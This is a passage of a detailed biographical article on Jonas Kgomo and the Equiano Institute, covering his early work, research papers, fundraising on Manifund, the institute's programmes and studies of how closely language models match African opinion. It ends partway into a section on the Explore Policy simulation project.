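# Jonas Kgomo, Founder of the Equiano Institute: Career, Work and Public Views

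## Education, early work and the route to AI safety

Jonas Kgomo is a research engineer and the founder and director of the Equiano Institute, a small research organisation that works on artificial intelligence (AI) and technological development in Africa. By his own account, he studied mathematics and computer science, worked at young software companies and launched a journal about human progress before he proposed an AI safety laboratory for the continent. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Its technical part, AI alignment, is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Kgomo is more interested in AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

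Almost everything public about Kgomo's early career comes from Kgomo himself, in short biographical notes, a funding proposal and forum posts. Where someone else published the text, he probably supplied the facts. Outside institutions do use his present title. For example, *Jonas Kgomo*, a speaker page from the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS-PSL), lists him as the institute's founder for two conference sessions on 11 February 2025.

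### Degrees, start-ups and a journal

The fullest account of those years is a two-sentence note in *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, Kgomo's funding proposal for the institute on Manifund, a website where charitable projects publish proposals and donors discuss and fund them in public. According to the note, he has a BSc in mathematics from Istanbul University and an MSc in computer science from the University of Sussex, in England. *Jonas Kgomo*, an undated contributor profile from the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, lists the same universities and subjects but no degrees. The match is reassuring, but it is weak evidence if both texts came from the same person.

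The Manifund note also mentions Kgomo's experience at early-stage software companies and his place in the 2022 cohort of Entrepreneur First. The firm picks people who may not yet have the team, product or plan that most start-up investors look for. One of its founders told TechRound that it invests time and money in individuals, helps each of them find a co-founder and develop an idea, and then helps the pair start a technology company. EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First*, a notice for the spring 2025 programme in London, describes the same offer and states that applicants need no particular "badges or achievements".

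A place in a cohort therefore shows that the firm thought Kgomo a promising founder, but not that he founded anything there. The co-founder told TechRound that more than 2,000 people had gone through the programmes, which had produced more than 300 companies. If a typical company starts with two founders, about 600 of those participants founded one and most left without a company.

The last item in the note is an overlay journal for progress studies, the study of why science, technology and living standards advance, and how to speed that up. Kgomo's journal was to cover the progress "we make as a civilisation in technology, science and policy". The editors of an overlay journal choose from papers already posted on a public server, arrange reviews, and publish links to the papers they accept. One person with a website and some willing reviewers can run one at very little cost, which may be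 why a software engineer would pick the format.

Progress studies was then a tiny field. In September 2020 Jason Crawford, who writes the blog *The Roots of Progress* and was well placed to know, wrote that the new online magazine *Works in Progress* was the only publication he knew of dedicated to the subject (Crawford, 2020). Kgomo's journal may have been among the first, or it may have started two years later and ended after one issue. No public source appears to settle this or to give the journal's title, contents or fate. Public sources also don't appear to name the software companies, date the degrees and jobs, or link to code from the period.

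### The forum account

Kgomo's interests in these years show more clearly in comments he left on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and is a major source of people and money for AI safety. It overlaps with progress studies, and it was not unusual to be interested in both, as Kgomo was. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford compare the two as social movements, and Clara Collier traces both to a milieu of "California techies crossed with wonky economists".

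The account named Jonas K, formerly "monadica", almost certainly belongs to Kgomo. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, a post from this account about a policy simulation project, lists Jonas Kgomo as a contact alongside a collaborator, Echo Huang. The account's page links to the Equiano Institute's website, and its other post, *Things Going Surprisingly Well in AI (2025 Review)*, introduces a survey of AI projects in Africa.

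Kgomo's forum profile, under the name Jonas K, shows two posts, nine comments and 20 points of karma, a tally of readers' votes. Most of the comments are a few sentences long, and a couple are just requests to meet people. They are good evidence of what he was reading and asking about, but he doesn't explain in them why he took up AI safety. Only two of the comments can be roughly dated.

### Progress and the hardware lottery

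The earlier of the two comes from *AMA*, a question session that Crawford (2020) opened on the forum on 3 December 2020. Kgomo asked whether there is an empirical way to measure progress, and doubted that progress is linear. His examples were technologies that had stalled and come back. Virtual reality drew great interest in the 1980s, faded in the 1990s and revived in 2012 with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset maker Oculus. Kgomo said AI lost ten years after Marvin Minsky criticised Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. He said progress seemed "stochastic", meaning partly random, and hard to model. He also asked whether a new golden age would need a new city, rebuilt universities and governments, a catastrophe, or slow reform.

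Crawford agreed that progress is not linear. He replied that no single number measures progress and that gross domestic product, the usual fallback, has all kinds of problems, so in practice one looks at several measures together.

In the same comment, Kgomo brought up the "hardware lottery". AI researcher Sara Hooker uses this term to argue that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, and that a better idea can fail because there is no machine to run it on. Kgomo applied this to the perceptron, which Rosenblatt had meant to be a physical machine but which first ran as software. If Hooker is right, the history of AI is a poor guide to which ideas were good, and a measure of progress that counts only successful ideas will miss those the available hardware couldn't support.

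Less than three years later, Kgomo co-authored a paper with Hooker. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested one part of the argument by examining how hard it is to move AI software from one kind of chip to another. Kgomo is third of the five authors and is listed as a member of the Cohere for AI Community, an open research group attached to the AI company Cohere. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and is the strongest evidence of his technical work.

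The team sampled functions, which are single operations such as sorting a list of numbers, from the three main software libraries for machine learning: TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX. Each sample combined the 20 most used functions with five random ones from every tenth of the popularity ranking. After exclusions, a little over 60 remained per library. The researchers adapted each library's own tests by hand and ran them on a GPU, the graphics chip that most AI researchers use, and on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip. They counted a function as a failure if any of its tests would not run, and they timed the rest.

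| Library | Functions that failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Functions that failed wholly or partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 10% in one count, 8% in another | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that did run on both chips, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function took about 6,000 times as long. JAX, which Google's engineers designed with the TPU in mind, mostly ran faster on it. PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU slightly more often than its functions in general.

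Mince and colleagues conclude that such friction keeps researchers on the tools they already have and so discourages unusual ideas. Their numbers support the first claim well, but the second is an inference, since the study measures what researchers lose by switching tools, not the ideas they dropped because of that loss. The tests also ran short single operations, unlike the long training runs of real projects, and used library versions that are now years old. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (2026) still cites the work.

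None of this is AI safety. It is progress studies with a benchmark attached, and it fits the 2020 comment closely.

### From chips to politics

Hardware also led Kgomo to policy. In an undated comment he discussed compute governance, which EA Forum's *Compute governance* defines as the part of AI governance that deals with controlling access to computing resources. Its rationale is that advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count and restrict far more easily than ideas. Kgomo thought the work needed people from many disciplines and proposed "co-design labs" where they would develop software, hardware and policy together. He then asked what aptitudes someone in the field should have, which suggests he may have been considering it himself.

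The second comment with a rough date is about who should hold such control, which is a political matter. It summarises the views of Carla Cremer, a researcher who has criticised how the EA movement handles risk, and of Igor Krawczuk. They see AI risk as an old problem of politics, power and control that has known solutions, and they want accounts of how AI might cause harm to be based on empirical work. Cremer also warns that some dangers are missed when experts sort risks into categories such as climate or biology. The proposed remedy is deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question at length before they decide it. AI tools could help many more people take part, if those people can see how the algorithms work.

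The summary on Jonas K's page of short posts matches, almost sentence for sentence, the programme notes for episode #99 of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, dated 5 February 2023. Kgomo did not write it himself. He cut a remark about FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed effective altruist causes, and added no opinion of his own. So he posted the summary on or after the episode's date and found the argument worth passing on, though whether he agreed with all of it is unknown.

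Kgomo took a similar view, in his own words, in another comment on a scheme for funding alignment research. He suggested adding liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust, and quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up private gifts in a way that favours projects with many supporters. Under the standard quadratic rule, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives (√100)² = $100, with no top-up. The rule therefore shifts influence from rich donors to large groups of small donors. It is less clear that these groups can tell good alignment research from bad, and Kgomo did not address this beyond saying that the scheme would need some tweaking to suit EA.

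His criticism of EA itself was friendly. He wrote that he loved the Centre for Effective Altruism, which does much of the movement's community work, but that the EA conferences he had attended still needed to improve on diversity, including the representation of women. He proposed a chapter that would actively support Black people, and programmes in Africa as well as donations. His sharpest example was 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. He thought its advice suited someone in the Global North (the richer countries), and asked what it would look like if the aim were to end unemployment in southern Africa. This is a fair point about audience, because advice on choosing among good jobs helps little where jobs are scarce, though 80,000 Hours could reply that it never aimed to end unemployment.

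He also asked the forum how an effective altruist would answer Elon Musk's suggestion that companies such as Tesla and SpaceX are themselves philanthropy, and the charge that building a company does more good than giving to causes. One reader replied that the two views do not conflict. The question was practical for him, since he at some point joined a programme for company founders and later ran a research organisation funded by donations.

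*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined Kgomo's interests in measurement and Africa by examining the indices that rank countries by their readiness for AI. Kgomo is fifth of the six authors and one of three from the Equiano Institute, with an address in Nairobi. The publisher received the paper on 27 November 2023, two months after *The Grand Illusion* appeared.

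The team checked how many of the African Union's 55 members each index covers. The 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index included 16. The index from the consultancy Oxford Insights covered the most, with 52, but its open data score relies on a survey with information on only 23 African states. Countries without information receive a zero instead of a "not available", so a government can rank as unready because its data is missing.

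Diallo and colleagues then read the laws and strategies of four countries: Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola. Mauritius had the highest score in Africa, but they found weaknesses in its data regulation that the score did not reflect. They also thought Kenya's low government score did not reflect how much political effort the country had put into accommodating AI. They call the study preliminary, and four countries are too few to show how misleading the rankings are across the continent. The zeros are a clearer fault, and the index's compilers could correct them without changing how they define readiness.

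## Founding the Equiano Institute: the plan, the people and the money

In 2023 Kgomo moved from asking questions on a forum to starting an organisation, and asked donors on Manifund for $120,000. His proposal, *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, was for a new laboratory on the continent under the name Equiano Project. The comments below it on Manifund indicate its approximate date. In one of the earliest, Kgomo links to an interactive map of language models' opinions that the AI company Anthropic released with a paper in June 2023. The site showed that comment as more than a year old in January 2025, so he wrote it between June 2023 and about January 2024, probably while the proposal was still open for pledges.

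The name almost certainly honours Olaudah Equiano, though Kgomo doesn't appear to have explained it in public. House Divided, a history site, describes Equiano as an enslaved man who later moved to England and wrote an account of his life to rally the British public against the slave trade. A different organisation, The Equiano Project, is also named after him. It is a forum for debate on race, identity and culture that dates from August 2020. Kgomo's proposal already linked to a website at equiano.institute, and within about a month he was writing of the "Equiano Institute". The clash of names may have been a reason for choosing "Institute", but he doesn't mention it.

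### What the laboratory was for

The most concrete of the proposal's six goals was to train African researchers in AI safety through courses, mentoring and research projects. Kgomo also promised workshops, conferences and partnerships with universities, governments and companies.

The alignment work was to concentrate on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. These include many African languages. Kgomo doesn't explain the connection with safety, but a plausible one is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests mostly in English may behave less reliably in languages that were rare in its training data.

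He also wanted to advance mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts compute its answers, for African models and data. He wanted a regional version because African data sets are often small and noisy. That is a good reason to more carefully test models trained on such data. It is less clear how an African interpretability technique would differ, because these methods mainly examine the model, whatever data it was trained on.

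The remaining goals were to build "indigenous" AI models that people can understand, to write policy frameworks, and to study how AI might affect productivity and jobs in Africa. The proposal has no timetable, city or first project. Its budget lists five categories without amounts: salaries, research expenses, equipment and software, conferences and workshops, and outreach.

Manifund also asks applicants how their project could do harm. Kgomo thought misuse was very unlikely, but acknowledged that someone might use the research to learn which people technology discriminates against and then widen the disparities. He didn't discuss a more common worry in AI safety, that people who learn to build and study advanced models may go on to make them more powerful instead of safer.

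### The team and its advisers

When asked for a track record on similar projects, Kgomo gave short biographies of four team members, including himself, and two advisers. The biographies describe what each person was doing as of 2023.

Joel Christoph brought a background in economics and policy. He was a doctoral researcher in economics at the European University Institute and a former research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Claude Formanek (misspelled "Formaken" in the proposal) was the practising AI engineer. He worked at the AI company InstaDeep while doing a doctorate at the University of Cape Town on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He was also involved in other AI safety initiatives in Africa. JJ Balisanyuka-Smith had a degree in cognitive science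 and mathematics from Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, had done early research work at Cohere, and was interested in machine learning theory and in compressing AI models.

The advisers had the closest ties to AI safety. Tyna Eloundou, a researcher at OpenAI, had published on detecting harmful content and on how much language models might affect the labour market. Her labour market research matched the laboratory's economic aims. Cecil Abungu studied AI risk with a focus on the Global South, including how AI could lead to extreme inequality and concentrated power. He had received early-career support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

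The group was credible on policy and economics, but none of the six biographies mentions interpretability or African-language technology, two of the laboratory's main technical subjects. Only Formanek's lists an African affiliation. Kgomo doesn't say how much time anyone had agreed to give.

### The money

By January 2025 the proposal had raised $2,450, about 2% of its goal. Public sources don't appear to give a later total.

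Kgomo's Manifund proposal nearly raised nothing. Manifund declines all pledges to a proposal if they don't reach its minimum in time, and Kgomo missed his minimum of $1,000. Rachel Weinberg, who handled the proposal for Manifund, then spoke to him, reopened it and cut the minimum to $500. She told three donors, including Vincent Weisser, who gave $400, that their pledges would now go through unless they objected. The pledges at that point must have totalled at least $500 but less than $1,000, so most of the $2,450 came later.

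It is harder to establish whether Kgomo had received money before this. The proposal's answer to the question about other funding is "We are currently not funded." In a later comment, however, he tagged Leopold Aschenbrenner and Linchuan Zhang as having "regranted us before Manifund". In regranting, a donor gives a budget to trusted individuals, who choose the recipients. Manifund says the FTX Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund, pioneered the model in 2022. One of the names on the fund's first public report on its grants, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), is "leopold".

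A grant from that fund would fit Kgomo's remark, but no public grant record appears to confirm one. His two statements are compatible, since an earlier grant could have run out by 2023 or paid for another project, such as his progress studies journal. He did say clearly that the laboratory had no funds for its first 30 days.

### A laboratory or scholarships

On what he said was the last day before the site archived the proposal, Kgomo tagged four people and asked for their attention. Joel Becker replied that he had a wide professional network but knew little about AI research labs. Gavriel Kleinwaks was concentrating on biosecurity and policy and didn't feel able to judge an AI project, and neither rejected the idea on its merits.

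Anton Makiievskyi, the third, thought only one of the goals, training AI safety scholars, might have a significant impact. He thought it would do so only if it had a chance of finding people who could contribute to "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work on preventing AI from causing human extinction. He wasn't sure that a laboratory in Africa was the most efficient way to find them, and thought scholarships or targeted outreach would probably do better.

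Kgomo agreed that training was the main part of the project and said he wanted to launch a broader search for talent. He added that the group was already doing targeted outreach and community building, which took less effort than starting a laboratory. His model was the "grassroots research lab", and he gave three examples that he considered proven in Africa: Masakhane, a volunteer community that builds technology for African languages; Deep Learning Indaba, which holds gatherings to strengthen machine learning on the continent; and Cohere For AI's open community, to which he belonged.

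Kgomo concedes more than he seems to in this reply, because if the group was really a community doing outreach, it was already close to what Makiievskyi recommended, and "laboratory" mostly described an ambition. His examples are also weaker than he suggests. They show that volunteers in Africa can organise serious machine learning work, but none was set up mainly to produce safety researchers.

The two men also wanted the training for different reasons. Makiievskyi was looking for people to work on extinction risk. Kgomo wanted a community that could advise on AI governance and do alignment research "especially for reducing disparities, bias and suffering". He labelled the suffering "s-risk", a term that usually means suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond the harms he was describing. Few options would suit Makiievskyi's purpose better than a scholarship, which can send a promising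 student to wherever the best mentors are. Kgomo's purpose depends more on people who know African languages, and who know African governments and stay in touch with them.

Abungu later made a fuller case for local expertise with Wiaterek and Okolo in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025). They argue that the risks of advanced AI will probably fall disproportionately on Africa, and that the continent needs its own experts to deal with them and to take a larger part in international governance. Scholarships could also supply those experts if enough of the scholars returned home.

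In an update after 30 days, Kgomo reported more than 40 researchers, a few of them high school students, and five projects with three to ten researchers each. The group was preparing a free online fellowship with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. It was also about to submit its first paper. The paper was about splitting a hard question into smaller ones for a language model to answer, using diagrams to trace how one step influences another.

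That is a lot of activity for a month without money, though the figures are Kgomo's own and he doesn't name the researchers. He says most of them came from Meta, MIT, Harvard, OpenAI and Cornell. This suggests that the project at first attracted people who already had access to leading institutions, though its stated purpose was to train those who didn't. Some of the researchers may well have been Africans working or studying abroad. A progress update from about May 2024, also on Manifund, shows that all the research still depended on volunteers.

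### Whose opinions language models reflect

Kgomo's last argument to Makiievskyi was that global inclusion in AI development is limited, and that as a result the opinions in models' outputs are less similar to those of people in Africa. He supported this with a link to the map that accompanies Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*.

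Durmus and colleagues took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and put them to one of Anthropic's models. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people in a country who had chosen that answer. The score for a country over n questions was

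S = (1/n) × Σ (1 − D),

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score of 1 means that the model and the country match exactly.

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Kgomo's claim is a fair interpretation of this pattern, although the paper's main findings don't single out any African country. The likely causes also support his claim, since the model had learned mostly from English text and from feedback given mainly by North Americans. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from a given country would respond did shift the answers towards that country's, but sometimes produced stereotypes. When asked how a Russian would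 respond, the model gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view that about 31% of Russians held.

Newer models show a similar gap. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5, with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. The models generally matched the United States, Canada and Chile well, while Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh were among the worst matches. The differences are moderate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt.

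In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading AI models ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, from the point of view of users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey answers. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys would predict. The gap was largest for Nigeria, the only African country in the test, at 1.85 points.

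Nigeria had the lowest survey score, which explains part of its gap, because a model that gives everyone similar advice will be furthest off where the score is lowest. That can't explain all of it, since India had almost the same score and a gap of only 0.82. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately with each other. And a survey average is a doubtful standard for advice, since a Nigerian who asks a chatbot whether to accept an arranged marriage may not want the majority's view.

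It matters for Kgomo's plan whether the models lack knowledge of African opinion or just don't use it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) found signs that models have some of this knowledge. They tested four models on 13 combinations of language and country, including Egypt, Morocco and Kenya. Three of the four came closest to the survey results when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer, and did less well when asked to play that person. With GPT-5.4, prediction cut the average distance to the survey answers from 0.34 to 0.27, and Kenya and Egypt were among the countries where the gains were consistently largest. However, the Kenyan comparison covers only people interviewed in English, so it provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

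Building models in Africa would not automatically close the gap either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on survey data from the three countries, and none matched its home country best. The Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents. Extra training on the Polish model's five worst-matched groups brought its answers closer to the survey for all five and cut the measured bias by 16.8%. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. Afterwards, the largest errors were for older Chinese people instead of older Americans. A volunteer laboratory could make this kind of correction for African countries if it had good local survey data and checked how the change affected everyone else.

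## The institute's programmes and Kgomo's current role

In about May 2024 Ryan Kidd, another Manifund user, asked Kgomo whether the laboratory had made any progress. Kgomo replied with an update on the previous six months, which appears to be the fullest public account of the Equiano Institute's work. He reported a fellowship, training for United Nations diplomats, advice to UN agencies, help for OpenAI with African languages, two working groups and several peer-reviewed papers. He also asked for money to support its volunteer researchers.

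Two of the papers are easy to find. The rest is harder to check, because Kgomo gives almost no dates, names or numbers.

### The fellowship and the working groups

In 2023 Kgomo announced a free online fellowship with GovAI and BlueDot. He later wrote in the Manifund update that the institute had run a fellowship on AI governance and technical alignment, but he didn't mention either partner, so it is unclear whether they took part.

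*The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024), an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's online directory of public-interest technology projects, gives 2024 as the founding year. It describes the fellowship's aim as fairer AI in the Global South, especially Africa, and invites experts from government, universities and companies to collaborate. Its description of the fellowship as "a pioneering program" sounds like the institute's own wording, so the entry is good evidence that the institute advertised a fellowship but weak evidence of what happened in it.

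Neither source gives the number of fellows, the syllabus or what the fellows did afterwards. A donor would most want these details, since Kgomo had called training the main part of the project.

Kgomo also reported two working groups. One, which he calls the AI Working Group, deals with access to data, AI governance and African participation in AI development. It is almost certainly the Ubuntu AI Working Group, which the Civic Tech Field Guide lists among the institute's projects. Ubuntu is a southern African idea often summed up as "a person is a person through other people".

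The group's Civic Tech Field Guide entry, which also gives 2024 as the founding year, argues for a separate African effort on the grounds that AI affects regions differently and that scarce computing power, data and money can make its failures worse. This is plausible, since a country with little data on its own population will struggle even to notice that a model works badly for its people.

The other group, The Africa Oversight (TAO), is more technical. According to Kgomo, it uses several methods to evaluate AI systems and aims to develop a framework of best practices for building and using AI in Africa. He says both groups aim to make governments' use of AI transparent and accountable. Such oversight usually requires a government to let outsiders examine its systems, and Kgomo doesn't report that any government had agreed to this. The directory doesn't list TAO among the institute's projects,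 and TAO doesn't appear to have published an evaluation or a framework.

### The United Nations, Harvard and OpenAI

Kgomo wrote that the institute had helped the UN prepare for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of AI, by advising and training diplomats. Member states were still negotiating the compact when he wrote this, and they adopted it in September 2024. Small delegations rarely include an AI specialist, so even a short course could have been useful to them.

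Kgomo says he has trained UN diplomats, but he doesn't say which UN body arranged the training, how many diplomats attended or how long it lasted. It could have been one online seminar or months of work. He gives as little detail about advising the UN's development programme (UNDP) and its children's agency (UNICEF) on AI in Africa. He names no official, event or document that would let a reader confirm either claim.

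Kgomo also described the institute as a contributing member of a research network at Harvard's Ash Center. MINT Lab's *GETTING-Plurality Research Network* describes the network as a group led by Danielle Allen that studies how to develop and govern technology in support of democracy. Its partial list of partners does not include the Equiano Institute, but Kgomo claimed membership rather than partnership. The network would suit him because one of its partners, RadicalXChange, promotes quadratic funding, the method he had recommended on the EA Forum for alignment research.

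Kgomo's most striking claim is that the institute was helping OpenAI develop multilingual models that would work better in African languages. He listed this under "Open-Source Projects", which is odd because OpenAI's leading models at the time were not open. Perhaps the volunteers were contributing text or tests that anyone could use, but he doesn't explain. The institute did have a contact at OpenAI, its adviser Tyna Eloundou, which makes some cooperation believable but doesn't show that the two organisations had a formal arrangement.

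Kgomo hoped that this language work would become a core part of government services. In the Manifund update he cited two projects from outside the institute as signs of movement in that direction. Nigeria had launched its first multilingual language model, and Microsoft had started an initiative in Kenya that included models for Swahili and English. These examples show why he treated language as a safety matter. If a government answers questions about benefits or medicines through a chatbot, people who use a language the developers barely tested may get wrong answers and have nowhere else to ask.

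### A test with more than one right answer

The most original plan in the update was for a "more Plural MMLU". Kgomo wanted a version of Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a widely used test of AI models, that would capture differences between languages and cultures. The test has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

An invented question shows the problem. Two cars meet on a narrow road. To which side should each driver move?

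- A. The left
- B. The right
- C. Whichever side has more room
- D. Neither, since the smaller car should reverse

The answer is A in Kenya, where people drive on the left, and B in Nigeria, where they drive on the right. An ordinary answer key lists only one letter, so if it was written with Nigeria in mind, a model that correctly applies the Kenyan rule is marked wrong. Translating the question into Swahili doesn't fix this unless someone also changes the key.

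*IrokoBench* (2024), which another team published at about the same time, contains human translations of part of MMLU into 16 African languages, along with mathematics problems and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Because the questions are the same in every language, researchers can see how much worse a model does in Yoruba, say, than in English. A plural test would give up some of that comparability, since the correct answers would differ between a Kenyan and a Nigerian version. A translated test measures whether a model can apply the same knowledge in another language, while a plural test measures whether its answers are right for another place.

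The driving question is easy to fix by adding "in Kenya", because the law settles the answer. Kgomo called his approach "normative", which suggests that he also had in mind questions about what people ought to do, such as whether grown children should take in their parents. People in the same country disagree about that. A test could accept the majority's answer, accept several answers, or compare the spread of a model's answers with survey responses, as Durmus and colleagues did. Kgomo doesn't say which he preferred, and the institute doesn't appear to have released the test.

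### The papers

Kgomo wrote that the institute had published at Data for Policy, NeurIPS and other conferences, which he did not name. The Data for Policy paper, the study of AI readiness rankings by Diallo and colleagues, is the institute's clearest achievement. The organisers accepted it in February 2024, and the Global Center on AI Governance lists it in the conference's Africa-focused track on AI ethics. A version followed in the journal *Data & Policy*, and a library record dates that version to January 2025.

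Kadijatou Diallo and Jonathan Smith, who are not from the institute, designed the study, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the first draft. Kgomo, his Equiano colleagues Dorcas Nyamwaya and Richard Ngamita, and Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution analysed the countries, drafted the case studies and helped revise the paper. Kgomo is also the corresponding author of the journal version. The team declares no funding, which is consistent with his remark about volunteers.

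The case studies support a narrower criticism of the rankings than the paper's conclusion suggests. The team thought Angola's rank of 163rd out of 181 countries was about right, and the rankings seemed inaccurate mainly for countries in the middle. The team contradicts itself on Mauritius, arguing in one passage that the country's data score fails to capture its weak regulation and in another that the score shows its need for improvement.

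Diallo and colleagues also propose five indicators for future rankings. One would measure how fast a country adopts new technology instead of how much it already has, which would give African states credit for the rapid spread of mobile phones and mobile banking. In 2020, Kgomo had asked Jason Crawford a closely related question about measuring progress. The ranking's designers would have to decide whether to count absolute or proportional growth. If mobile banking grows from 10% to 20% of the population in one country and from 80% to 90% in another, both gain ten percentage points, but use doubles in the first and grows by only an eighth in the second. Measuring proportional growth would therefore favour countries that start from almost nothing.

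Another indicator would give credit for laws, strategies and government bodies devoted to AI. The evidence for Kenya is of this kind: an AI task force set up in 2018, a ten-year digital plan, and an order from President William Ruto in September 2023 to draft AI legislation. These show that the government was paying attention. They don't show that it could carry out its plans, so a ranking that rewarded them would partly measure ambition. (The remaining three indicators cover basic digital infrastructure, a country's economic circumstances and the influence of its neighbours.)

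The NeurIPS paper on moving AI software between chips is more Kgomo's work than the institute's, because it lists none of its authors under Equiano. It credits the first two, Fraser Mince and Dzung Dinh, with equal contributions.

The institute planned a first paper on factored cognition, which means splitting hard questions into smaller ones. The paper was to use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what information reaches each decision. It doesn't appear to have been released.

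The most likely trace of this work is a set of notes by Brian Muhia from August 2023. The podcast Lanfrica Talks introduced Muhia, an engineer, as chief technology officer of the institute's group on causality and interpretability. The notes don't mention the institute or a planned paper (Muhia, 2023), so the connection is an inference from their subject and date, which both fit. Muhia also brought an interest in interpretability, which nobody on the original team had listed.

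Muhia starts from programs that call a language model several times, feeding the output of one call into the next. He draws each program as a diagram, with one node for the user's request and others for the model's decisions. He then writes three rules that a computer can check. The first finds the paths between any two nodes, the second checks for a path from the request to a decision, and the third rejects the design if the two are not directly linked.

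If a program shortens a user's request and passes only the short version to the model, the request is connected to the model's decision only indirectly, so the design fails the check. This rule makes sense because the short version may leave out the condition the user cared about most. A developer could run the check with little effort before the program goes into use. But it covers only the flow of information. A model can receive the whole request and still fail to follow it, and preventing that is the harder part of alignment.

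### Later collaborators and Kgomo's role in 2026

Other people have continued to use the institute's name. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper from August 2025, lists Joanna Wiaterek under the institute and does not include Kgomo as an author. Wiaterek also wrote with Abungu and Okolo about African expertise in AI safety. Globethics' profile of Joel Christoph, one of its 2026 fellows, credits him with co-founding the institute, while Kgomo's biographies call Kgomo the founder and mention no co-founder. Christoph was on the team in the original proposal, so the accounts may just differ on what counts as founding.

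Kgomo was on the programme of an event at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 11 February 2025, while governments and companies were meeting in the city for the AI Action Summit. ENS-PSL lists him for two sessions. The morning session was about making different AI safety frameworks fit together, and the afternoon session, "Every Language Matters", was about how local innovators make AI more accessible and how the rest of the world could support them. The sessions match the two halves of the institute's work, governance and language. The speaker page has only titles, times and rooms, and does not describe what he argued.

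Kgomo, the institute's founder, is still its director in 2026. It is less certain how active the institute is now. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists it as active, but the entry was last changed in 2025, and a directory can keep that label long after a small group of volunteers has slowed down. Kgomo's other recent project, Explore Policy, uses simulation to study how AI affects society.

The Pulitzer Center lists him as a guest contributor, though his profile there doesn't link to any contributions. According to the profile, he is developing Fair Work Kenya, an initiative to understand and shape the future of work as AI spreads. He had already raised the subject of work in his original proposal and in his complaint about 80,000 Hours' careers advice.

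Fair Work Kenya doesn't appear to have published anything yet, and its methods, staff and funding are not public. Its name is easy to confuse with Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project that rates pay and conditions at companies such as ride-hailing apps, including in Kenya. Kgomo's profile doesn't mention a connection between the two.

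## Explore Policy and the case for simulating AI's effects on society

Explore Policy is a plan to test laws and other policies on a simulated population before a government tries them on a real one. Kgomo and three colleagues make the case for it in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, the fullest public statement of views he shares. They sign the post only as "Jonas, Echo, Joel, and Caleb", but the project's home page, Exploratory Policy's *Causal Scenario Planning*, gives their full names and roles. Joel Christoph, from the Equiano Institute's original team, is chief executive. Caleb Maresca is chief technology officer, Echo Huang is chief operations officer, and Kgomo is "CPO", probably chief product officer.

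The post dates from 2025. *Decision Engines* (Huang, 2025), the version on the project's site, is dated 10 January. The EA Forum version is probably a few months newer, since it mentions AI 2027, a scenario about superhuman AI published in April 2025. Huang's is the only individual byline, so it is hard to tell which ideas are Kgomo's own, though he had already doubted in his 2020 forum comment that progress is linear.

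### Four objections to AI forecasts

Jonas and colleagues first object that forecasters see AI improve as developers add computing power and data, then extend the trend in a straight line, even though a society adapts to change. They cite Threshold 2030, a conference where economists worked through how unemployment might rise as AI took over more tasks. They say the economists paid less attention to how the economy might reorganise, for example if people who lost their jobs started tiny businesses that run on AI.
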